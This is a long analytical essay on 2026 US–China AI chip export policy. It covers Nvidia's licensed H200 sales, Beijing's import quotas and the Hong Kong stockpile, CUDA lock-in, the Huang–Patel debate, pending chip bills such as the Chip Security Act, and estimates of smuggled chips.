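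Nvidia's Colette Kress confirmed on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. But she added that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and that its forecast included none, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

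The forecast alone would not show that sales had ended, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data center chips in China for the coming quarter and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Her statement about shipments is better evidence of a halt, though she did not say whether the halt was permanent.

She also gave no reason. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) connected the halt to tighter American controls, while CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) pointed to the extra scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales after Huang's departure. Nvidia may also have had no reason to send more chips while Beijing kept most of them out. If Washington's actions led to the halt, rather than Beijing's import limits, it is another example of the unreliable supply that critics of the controls describe.

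### Mainland China or Hong Kong?

Chinese companies can receive chips in Hong Kong without bringing them through mainland customs. Chinese regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. The Next Web therefore suspected that ByteDance's and Tencent's 20,000 chips might not have reached the mainland.

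Some H200s very probably reached the mainland with Beijing's permission. Goel, summarizing the Financial Times report, wrote that China had allowed small batches into the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), three people told Reuters in November that China had let some of the chips in during recent months, and one said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. No published figure separates the chips that entered the mainland from those that companies installed in Hong Kong.

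Most of the chips meant for China got no further than Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. If what Kessler said in July was right, nearly all of them had arrived in less than four months.

Hong Kong could not easily use 600,000 H200s. The city has about 581 megawatts of data center capacity, and each H200 draws about 700 watts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Running all 600,000 would take 420 megawatts, or 72% of the city's capacity, before counting cooling and other server parts. Other customers already use much of that capacity. A person familiar with the situation called it "a dilemma" and hoped Beijing would gradually relax its control.

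The RTX 5090D V2, the gaming card that customs began blocking in May, was probably still blocked in early December. The summer's reports about the H200 did not mention it, and there appear to be no later reports of customs letting it in again. This is weak evidence, because customs never announced the ban and could have lifted it without an announcement too.

### How many chips did $2.4 billion buy?

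Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. If all $2.4 billion in revenue came from H200s and each sold for the $30,000 to $40,000 that HotHardware assumed in January, Nvidia sold 60,000 to 80,000 chips. Its phrase "Hopper data centre products" could also cover the weaker and cheaper H20, in which case it sold more chips with lower average performance.

Resale prices in China were much higher. A university tender in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Reuters' source said sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That comes to more than $110,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. These prices are a poor guide to what Nvidia charged, because resellers profit from the shortage. If Nvidia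 had charged $66,000 per chip, it would have sold only about 36,000 chips.

The estimate of 60,000 to 80,000 chips would supply six to eight companies if each received about 10,000, which is consistent with the "several" in Reuters' account. Nvidia also can't have counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, because 600,000 chips at the same prices would have brought in $18 billion to $24 billion.

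The table compares the estimate with the other quantities, counting each H200 at a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

| | H200 chips | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August | about 20,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Estimated Nvidia sales to China, quarter to 25 October | 60,000–80,000 | 0.9–1.3 billion |
| Beijing's reported quota | fewer than 200,000 | less than 3.2 billion |
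| Beijing's conditional approvals in January | more than 400,000 | more than 6.3 billion |
| Stock in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | 9.5 billion |
| Limit under US licenses for ten companies | 750,000 | 11.9 billion |
| Orders reportedly placed by January | about 2 million | 31.6 billion |

Chinese companies therefore seem to have bought less than half of their quota, which was less than half of what they had requested. If they had bought 200,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $12,000. The sales were also only 3% or 4% of the two million chips that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered by January.

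That order figure is hard to reconcile with the quota report, which implies a request for somewhat more than 400,000 chips. The order figure may be larger because it includes many more buyers, or orders that companies placed with Nvidia before asking Beijing for permission. The American limit is also uncertain. The Financial Times put it at 100,000 chips per company, but The Next Web found no other source for a change from 75,000.

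### Rationing as a policy

Trivium called the quota a "just enough" policy. It let Chinese labs keep training their models, left the inference market to Chinese chipmakers, and kept Nvidia from crowding out those chipmakers' efforts to sell training chips. Trivium expected the labs to still have less computing power than their American competitors.

Beijing had reason to help the labs at that moment, because a shortage of training chips could have made them fall further behind their American rivals. Goel reports that Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips for inference but that most still relied on Nvidia for training. They were trying to keep up with American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the Chinese company Moonshot had just released a model that came close to the best American ones.

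Beijing's reason for setting a limit is less obvious. Huawei already had more demand than it could supply, so an imported H200 usually wouldn't have taken a sale from it in 2026. The limit makes more sense as protection for later years. Huawei plans to launch a new training chip in early 2027, and it will need customers who haven't just filled their data centers with H200s and written more software for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Scarcity also helps Chinese chipmakers charge higher prices, which help pay for new products.

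The size of the quota fits this explanation. The quota of fewer than 200,000 H200s would provide at most about half as much computing power as the low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, while the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would provide about 1.6 times as much as that estimate. Beijing could therefore admit the quota, but not the whole stock, without overwhelming its most important chipmaker.

Rationing also gives the government power over the companies. A company with permission to buy 10,000 H200s at $40,000 each would pay about $260 million less than at the price in the university tender. Because the NDRC approves each purchase separately, Beijing can favor companies that also buy Chinese chips. No report shows that it has made this a formal condition, but the savings give companies a reason to buy them anyway.

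Diplomacy may have played a part too. Trivium noted that the limited imports would let Trump claim a win while Beijing conceded little, and Xi's planned September visit made the timing convenient. But a gesture meant mainly for Trump would have worked better if made publicly, and the details came from unnamed sources. The restrictions on how companies could use the chips also offered Trump no benefit and fit the domestic explanation much better.

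### Security hawks and development boosters

Shortly after the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described a dispute inside the Chinese government in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. "Security hawks" distrusted American chips and would accept them only as a stopgap until China's AI industry could do without them. "Development boosters" gave more weight to the needs of AI companies, which wanted American chips for work that Chinese chips could not do well. Lee wrote that earlier openings for the H200 had failed because Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued over whether the purchases would deepen China's dependence.

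Lee proposed judging which side was gaining by how many chips China actually imported and what companies used them for. By that test, the boosters got chips let in, but mostly on the hawks' terms. Chinese companies wanted hundreds of thousands of chips or more, but China let in only tens of thousands and restricted them to training on public data. This was still a gain for the boosters, since no H200s had reached Chinese customers as of May.

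Lee also asked whether a change in policy would mean that Chinese leaders had become confident in domestic chips or that the shortage had become too severe to ignore. The terms suggest some of each. Beijing reserved inference for Chinese processors, which showed some confidence that they could handle it. But it probably wouldn't have made an exception for training if it had thought Huawei could supply the labs with chips for that purpose.

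Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, writing in the same forum, suggested another reason for reluctance. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Powers-Riggs argued that Chinese leaders could dismiss reliance on Nvidia as a temporary necessity, but that relying on Taiwan would remind them how important the island had become. This may have made it easier for the hawks to argue their case, but it does not explain why Beijing chose a quota or why it relented in the summer.

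Lee's account is plausible, but the imports don't prove it. A united government that wanted both strong AI labs and strong chipmakers could have chosen the same compromise. The agencies involved also don't divide neatly into two camps. The NDRC, for instance, has reason to care about both the growth of AI companies and the success of domestic chipmakers.

### Demand for another Nvidia chip

The companies' orders show that they still wanted Nvidia chips. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,400 each. The RTX PRO 5500 is a Blackwell workstation card that complies with US export rules. Chinese customers ordered more than six million cards in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

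Nvidia could not make nearly that many. One source told Reuters that partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. One large buyer forecast internally that Nvidia would deliver up to 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, or about 12% of the orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Buyers who expect only a small fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the six million cards ordered probably exceed real demand. But even 700,000 cards would cost about $8 billion, and companies would not plan to buy them if Chinese chips met their needs.

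The companies had shown little interest in the similar RTX 6000D the year before because they hoped that Washington would allow stronger chips, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That can't be the whole explanation, since China's internet regulator had also told companies to cancel orders for that card. By October 2026 the hope had faded and computing power was still scarce.

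These orders will test Beijing's policy more than the H200 did, because the companies want the cards mainly for inference, which the July terms reserved for Chinese processors. Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in early 2027, so it was still unclear whether customs would let large numbers in.

### Had Beijing learned to stop buying?

The summer's imports show that Beijing had not decided to do without American AI chips altogether. It had kept the H200 out for months, but let some in when Chinese labs needed computing power. The evidence is even stronger that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products, since they ordered the RTX PRO 5500 and buyers faced high prices for H200s in the unofficial market.

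The narrower claim that Beijing will no longer let its AI industry depend on American chips is still plausible. China bought $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter, but it limited their number and use and kept developing replacements. Brookings concluded in June that American companies had lost the Chinese market for good. That is wrong if it means they could sell nothing there, but it may still be right if it means Nvidia will not regain its former dominance.

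The episode also gives some reason to doubt that fear of an American cutoff was Beijing's main motive. A government with that fear should want to stock up while it can. By November, 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, where Washington would have found it hard to take them back, but Beijing would not let most of them into the mainland. A desire to protect Huawei's future sales explains that refusal better. Fear of a cutoff could still have contributed, because companies that built their software around those chips would need more from Nvidia when they expanded.

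## Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

Selling AI chips to China gives Chinese labs more computing power now and may help Nvidia keep its position in a large market later. Most of the American debate is about which effect matters more. The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger, because Chinese companies keep ordering Nvidia chips and saying that they lack computing power. The later benefit depends on how hard it is for customers to switch away from Nvidia's software, and on whether Beijing will let the company compete.

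Jensen Huang argued for selling the chips to China in a podcast interview on 15 April 2026. His host, Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, said he had not made up his mind and liked to play devil's advocate, then argued for withholding them. They spoke a month before Chinese customs began blocking the RTX 5090D V2, so neither was responding to that ban, though Beijing had been keeping out the H200 since January.

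### Who makes each case, and what they stand to gain

Huang runs Nvidia, which would sell the chips. He told Patel that the company no longer had the very large share of the Chinese market it once held. In the quarter to 25 October, licensed sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so it could recover a lot of business there if both governments allowed it.

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, is the best-known executive who opposes the chip sales. Patel recalled him comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea while Boeing bragged that it had made the missile casings. Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose the sales, because it competes with Chinese labs and needs chips that Chinese buyers would also bid for. Huang hinted at this when he said that giving up the Chinese market was "all for the benefit of one company". Anthropic also runs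 its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, so it depends less on Nvidia's goodwill than many AI companies do.

Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appear above, does not sell chips or models. But he worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, which wrote the first controls, so he is defending a policy he was close to. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) found many of Huang's arguments in the interview incoherent, but he had already argued in January that the controls were working.

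### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Huang's argument for selling depends heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A developer usually writes an AI model in a framework, a toolkit such as PyTorch, and rarely deals with the chip directly. The framework passes each operation to a library, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, or NCCL, which moves data between chips. These libraries run kernels, short programs written for a particular kind of chip, and Nvidia has spent almost two decades tuning them for its own hardware.

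A finished model is mostly a long list of numbers, and any chip with enough memory can store them. The fast code that uses the numbers is much harder to move to another chip. Engineers have to replace the libraries, rewrite any custom kernels and divide the work differently to suit the new chip's memory and links. They then have to check that the new system gives the same answers and, if it doesn't, find out whether the mistake is in their own code or the supplier's. Huang said that developers using CUDA can usually assume the mistake is their own, which saves them a great deal of time.

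The number of Nvidia chips already in use helps keep developers and buyers with the company. Huang told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use and that every cloud company had them. Developers tend to write for CUDA first because their software can then run on so many machines. Buyers then choose Nvidia because the software they want already works on its chips.

Huang wants Chinese developers to remain part of this system. He said China has half of the world's AI developers and contributes more open models than any other country. If Chinese labs build these models on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on Nvidia chips when a company in India or the Middle East downloads them. If the labs build on Huawei's chips, the same company may have a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips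 first. By early May, Huawei's newest chip supported inference for DeepSeek's V4, so part of what he feared had happened while Beijing was refusing the H200.

### Can AI models move between chips?

Large American labs already move their models between chips. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and that two of the three leading models, Claude and Gemini, were arguably trained on TPUs. OpenAI uses Triton, a programming language that lets engineers write kernels that are less tied to one company's chips. Five very large customers account for about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and all of them can afford to write their own kernels. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and models tuned for Nvidia do not run better on other chips.

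Both can be right, because the cost of switching depends much less on a company's size than the savings do. Suppose moving to another chip costs $50 million in engineers' time. A lab that spends $2 billion a year on chips would recover this within a year if the new chips were 2.5% cheaper. A startup that spends $2 million a year would need 25 years to recover it, even if the new chips were free.

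CUDA therefore ties small developers to Nvidia much more firmly than it ties the largest labs. In China, the largest labs are also the ones that worry Washington most. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance have strong engineers and a government that wants them to switch away from Nvidia. Selling chips to China might keep thousands of smaller developers there on CUDA, but it would give the United States little lasting hold over the leading labs.

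Patel also said that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without preventing strong Chinese competitors from emerging. Huang answered that people can easily switch car brands but not computing platforms, and cited how long the x86 and Arm processor designs have lasted. The distinction works for Tesla but less well for Apple, whose phones come with a software platform that many developers write for.

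If platforms are as hard to leave as Huang says, Chinese labs that lose access to Nvidia's chips will struggle for some time, as supporters of the controls want, but they will also be slow to come back, as Huang fears. If switching is easy, Chinese models tuned for Huawei's chips pose little danger to Nvidia in other countries, because Nvidia's engineers can adapt the models to its own chips. Huang cannot easily argue both that withholding chips barely slows Chinese labs and that the switch to Huawei would be very hard to reverse, unless the labs have already done most of the work of switching. He came close to saying they had when he told Patel that the controls had forced China's AI industry to focus on its own chip designs and that this had "already happened".

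### Would Nvidia's absence strengthen Huawei?

Huang argued that American policy had "accelerated" China's chip industry, citing Huawei's record year and the Chinese chip companies that had recently gone public. He said similar policies had driven American telecommunications equipment companies out of almost the entire world market.

Chinese toolmakers gained customers after Washington restricted foreign tools, which supports part of this argument. But Huawei could not fill its orders in 2026, so most imported H200s would have added to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

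Imports reduce China's total computing power only if each unit imported eventually prevents more than one unit of Chinese production. That could happen over many years if Huawei lost the revenue it needed to expand. It is unlikely in the near term, because SMIC's manufacturing capacity and a memory shortage limit Huawei's production more than a lack of customers does. Beijing would also probably replace some of the lost revenue with subsidies.

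Huang's wording also leaves out Beijing's role by suggesting that Washington alone had given up the market. By mid-April, Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales, and Nvidia needs both governments' consent to compete in China. The best evidence that Nvidia could still win customers there is the $35 billion order for RTX PRO 5500 cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly placed in the fall.

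Supporters of the controls add that Beijing intends to replace Nvidia whatever Washington allows, so sales would help Chinese labs in the meantime without preserving Nvidia's market in China. Huang dismissed this as a "loser attitude" and said that Nvidia's share was growing. His confidence may be justified where Nvidia can compete freely, but it does not address the objection that Beijing can close the market whenever Huawei is ready.

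### If China has enough computing power, why does it need Nvidia?

Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China had plenty of that kind of computing power. He said Chinese companies could link together more of their 7-nanometer chips, which he called "essentially Hopper", the generation of Nvidia chips behind most of the models then in use. He argued that cheap electricity would make up for the Chinese chips' inefficiency. He put Huawei's shipments at "millions", which is more than outside estimates support.

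Smith asked why, in that case, AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was earning about $120 billion a year in profit, mostly from AI. If a large group of cheap old chips worked just as well, Nvidia's customers would be wasting most of that money. If the newer chips do give American labs an important advantage, Chinese labs are at a disadvantage without them. Smith also noted that Huang praised Chinese researchers for clever algorithms they had invented because they were "limited in compute".

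Some of Huang's other figures weaken his case too. He said the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has all it needs. He also said Blackwell systems were 50 times better than Hopper, mostly because of better design and software rather than smaller transistors. This figure seems to describe energy efficiency in particular kinds of work, since a B200 has only 2.3 times the arithmetic performance of an H200. Even so, if Chinese chips are no better than Hopper, they are very far behind by Huang's own figures.

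When Patel asked how China could both want Nvidia chips and manage just as well without them, Huang said, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." That answer removes the outright contradiction, because China might have enough chips to train one dangerous model and still want better ones. But in that case, selling the chips gives Chinese labs something they would otherwise lack. Huang accepted this. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?"

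The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether additional computing power matters. Huang treated the danger as a threshold China had already passed, so extra chips would change little. Patel argued that every extra chip helps, because a lab with more of them can train a better model and run more copies of it. A million copies of a model searching for software flaws are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel's view better fits the behavior of AI companies, which keep buying chips long after training their first strong model.

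### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos shortly before the interview. According to Patel, the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system designed mainly for security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected American companies time to repair their software first. If a Chinese lab had built such a model before Anthropic did, these companies might have learned about the flaws from an attack.

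A simple calculation shows how chips translate into time. McGuire put the growth in computing power used for leading training runs at about 4.2-fold a year. If computing power were all that mattered, a lab with a fraction 1/*r* of its competitor's would be behind by

12 × ln(*r*) / ln(4.2) months.

A lab with half as much computing power would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth as much would be about 19 months behind. A lab that increased its computing power by 20% would gain about six weeks. Better algorithms can shorten such delays, and Huang insisted that most progress comes from algorithms. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithms cannot fully replace chips.

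A lead only helps if companies repair the flaws in time, and many will be slow or never install the repairs. The argument also depends on the leading lab choosing to warn defenders and on nobody stealing its model. Smith thought the case relied on many assumptions but was coherent. He also made a military version of the argument, that better AI could help balance China's superiority in manufacturing weapons such as drones.

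Huang agreed that it would be bad if China built the next Mythos first. He proposed that American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for, and that thousands of AI agents guard against misuse. Washington could do both and still withhold chips, so these are not really arguments for selling. Huang's objection to comparing AI chips with enriched uranium is stronger. A chip can serve an online store's customers as easily as it can serve hackers, and the reasoning behind the comparison would also justify controls on ordinary processors or even electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. Supporters of the controls do have difficulty deciding where to stop, but the problem is less serious for AI chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies sell them.

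### Do sales to China leave American buyers short?

Every chip Nvidia makes for China uses parts and factory time that could have gone into a chip for someone else. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer production in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The H200 uses an older process, so it competes with newer chips mainly for memory and packaging, which are also scarce.

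Huang told Patel that the industry could remove any bottleneck in chip production within two or three years, and that the United States was shorter on energy than on chips. He added that American labs were always the first to hear about new Nvidia products and had the first chance to buy them. If American data centers have no power for additional chips, they lose little when Nvidia sells some to China. But supporters of the controls consider those two or three years critical.

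The amounts are small so far. Nvidia probably sold 60,000 to 80,000 H200s to China in the quarter to October, with less than 1% of the combined performance of the chips it was expected to make in 2026. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November were equivalent to about 2% to 4% of that total. They are a more serious loss because no one was using them.

### If Beijing refuses the chips, what does a US ban add?

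An American ban only keeps out chips that Beijing would otherwise let in. It would have made no difference to the RTX 5090D V2 after 15 May, and little difference to the H200 in the spring. In the summer, though, Beijing's restrictions let through the chips its leading labs needed most. These were H200s for training, the use that supporters of the controls most want to prevent. A ban would have stopped those sales, which in one quarter came to between 15% and 21% of the low estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026.

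Without an American ban, Beijing can also let in American chips while Huawei can't make enough of its own, then shut them out once Huawei catches up. This is the worst pattern for the United States, because Chinese labs get help when they need it and Nvidia does not keep the customers.

A US ban on sales would also have drawbacks. The government would lose its 25% payment, roughly $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. Washington would also have less to offer in negotiations, and Chinese officials could tell reluctant companies that they had no alternative to Huawei. If Beijing intended to refuse American chips permanently, a US ban would hardly affect Nvidia or Chinese labs. But the effort both sides put into lobbying suggests they expect China to keep buying.

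### Policies between a ban and free sales

Few people in this debate want to allow all chip sales to China or forbid them all. Huang said in April that nobody was arguing for shipping everything to China at all times, and that the best chips should go to Americans first. The January 2026 rule on the H200 combines several compromises.

One option is to sell only older chips. This keeps Chinese buyers a generation behind, but an older chip can still be powerful. Huang said that most current models came from Hopper chips, and the H200 is the best of that generation. A rule tied to Nvidia's product generations would let China buy better chips every time Nvidia released a new one, even if the older chips were still just as dangerous. The January rule instead sets performance limits that stay fixed unless BIS changes them.

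Quotas limit total chip exports to China more directly. The January rule ties exports of each chip to its American sales, which protects a relative lead but doesn't cap Chinese computing power at any particular level. A chip that sells well in the United States could therefore still go to China in large numbers. Supporters of controls who worry about specific hacking or military abilities would need a fixed limit on quantity.

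The revenue share has little to do with security. It could reduce sales by raising prices, but many buyers would have paid an extra 25%, since Chinese resellers were asking well over $60,000 for an H200 that probably sold for $30,000 to $40,000. The revenue share also gives the Treasury a reason to want more sales.

Another approach is to give American customers priority. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting to China and other "countries of concern." The Senate passed it as part of the annual defense bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025), but negotiators removed it that December after reported resistance from the White House (Spiegelstuff, 2025, reposting The Hill). The January rule later included a weaker version, forbidding exports that delay American orders.

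### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would help enforce whatever limits the government sets. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it was introduced on 15 May 2025. That date counts against the argument that Congress created the bill in response to Trump's relaxation of the rules, which came seven months later, in December 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

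The bill does not prescribe one technology. A July 2025 draft allowed inspections at the buyer's site, regular certification by a US-based company that keeps control of the chips, and electronic location checks (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). An August 2025 version gave the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require location verification before export (text published by the House Rules Committee, 2025).

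An electronic check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server whose location is known. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer, because that would require a faster signal.

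The method has gaps. Each chip needs a secret digital key to prove its identity, and a smuggler who extracted the key could use it to make a machine in Singapore answer in the chip's place. Ordinary network delays also make it hard to tell whether a chip is in Hong Kong or just across the border in Shenzhen. Finally, the check does not identify the people who use the chip over a network.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that they could certainly track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is promoting his own bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to questions about his account.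 But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is technically infeasible.

### The bills in early December

By July 2026, supporters had lined up three bills for the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office. They were the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three.

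| Measure | Main effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restricts remote access | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Agreed for the defense bill |
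| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking tools; companies need US permission to service restricted tools in China | Agreed for the defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority | Removed from the previous year's defense bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report export violations | Passed by the Senate on 20 May 2026 |

The AI Overwatch Act would mainly turn existing policy into law, because BIS already presumes it will deny licenses for Blackwell data center chips. But Trump could no longer approve those chips in a deal with Xi Jinping. If the act became law at the end of December, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, but Congress would gain the power to block licenses. The performance limits in the final text will determine whether the act covers the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Blackwell card that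 Chinese companies have ordered in large numbers.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate without objection five days after Chinese customs began blocking the gaming card, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

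### How positions moved after May

Political support for restrictions grew during 2026, but mostly for reasons unrelated to China's ban. In November news broke of a relationship between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed whom some suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned and returned to his post within the month, ABC News reported. On 9 November senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, said the episode made the security concerns more urgent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Three days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

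The scandal is relevant to whether Nvidia can be trusted to follow the rules. That trust matters for the compromises, because quotas and conditions on use depend partly on what the seller knows and reports about its customers. The scandal provides no new evidence about CUDA lock-in, Huawei's capacity or the value of an American lead in AI.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). In his opening statement, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's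 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang does not defend such use either, but it is harder to tell whether chips sold to a company such as Alibaba would end up helping the military. In earlier years he confidently denied that China used American chips to train its weapons, but he showed no such confidence when House members questioned him on 1 December (CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026)).

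In his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) repeated the principles behind his April argument but not its conclusion. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and that open models were important. He did not ask Congress to allow sales to China or warn that Washington was giving up the market. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to "comply fully". At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

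This looks more like Huang backing away from Nvidia's lobbying than changing his mind. He had already told Patel in April that American buyers should come first, while Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that a legal requirement. Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against the measure and asked how Huang could now support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to, Faisal reported.

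Trump's position on the bills was still unclear. The White House had not commented on them in November, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors the bills, said White House support was the remaining hurdle. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Trump posted during the hearing that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if investigators found nothing important. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licensed the H200 sales, was due to appear before the same committee on 17 December.

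## How much American computing power reaches China by other routes?

Chinese companies have much more American computing power than they have bought under license. Traders divert restricted chips to China through third countries or with false paperwork, and Chinese companies rent chips in data centers abroad, which never pass through Chinese customs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is probably 700,000 to 1.2 million chips, compared with the 60,000 to 80,000 H200s that Nvidia sold there under license in the quarter to October.

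The two governments' bans are not a good measure of what Chinese labs can use. The labs could still use American chips after Beijing blocked the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2 and Washington barred Blackwell. The US government had no general restriction on renting chips until 19 November 2026.

### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), published on 4 December, presents some of SemiAnalysis's evidence. (Dylan Patel is not the podcast host who interviewed Jensen Huang.) The firm tracks how many AI chips leave the factories and how many reach data centers. For years it has counted many more chips shipped than data centers outside China report having, and it concludes that many of the missing chips went to China.

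Such a gap can also arise because some owners do not disclose their data centers, or because chips wait in warehouses for months until a building has power. These stocks can be large, as with the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. The firm therefore also uses public trade records, which others can check.

The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that difference need not involve any crime, because Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where they were made. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends 100 servers to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells 60 of them to China. Taiwan records 100 servers exported to Malaysia and none to China, and China records 60 servers from Taiwan. The gap looks the same whether the servers contain ordinary processors, which anyone may sell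 to China, or restricted AI chips. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and note that American and Taiwanese records don't match either.

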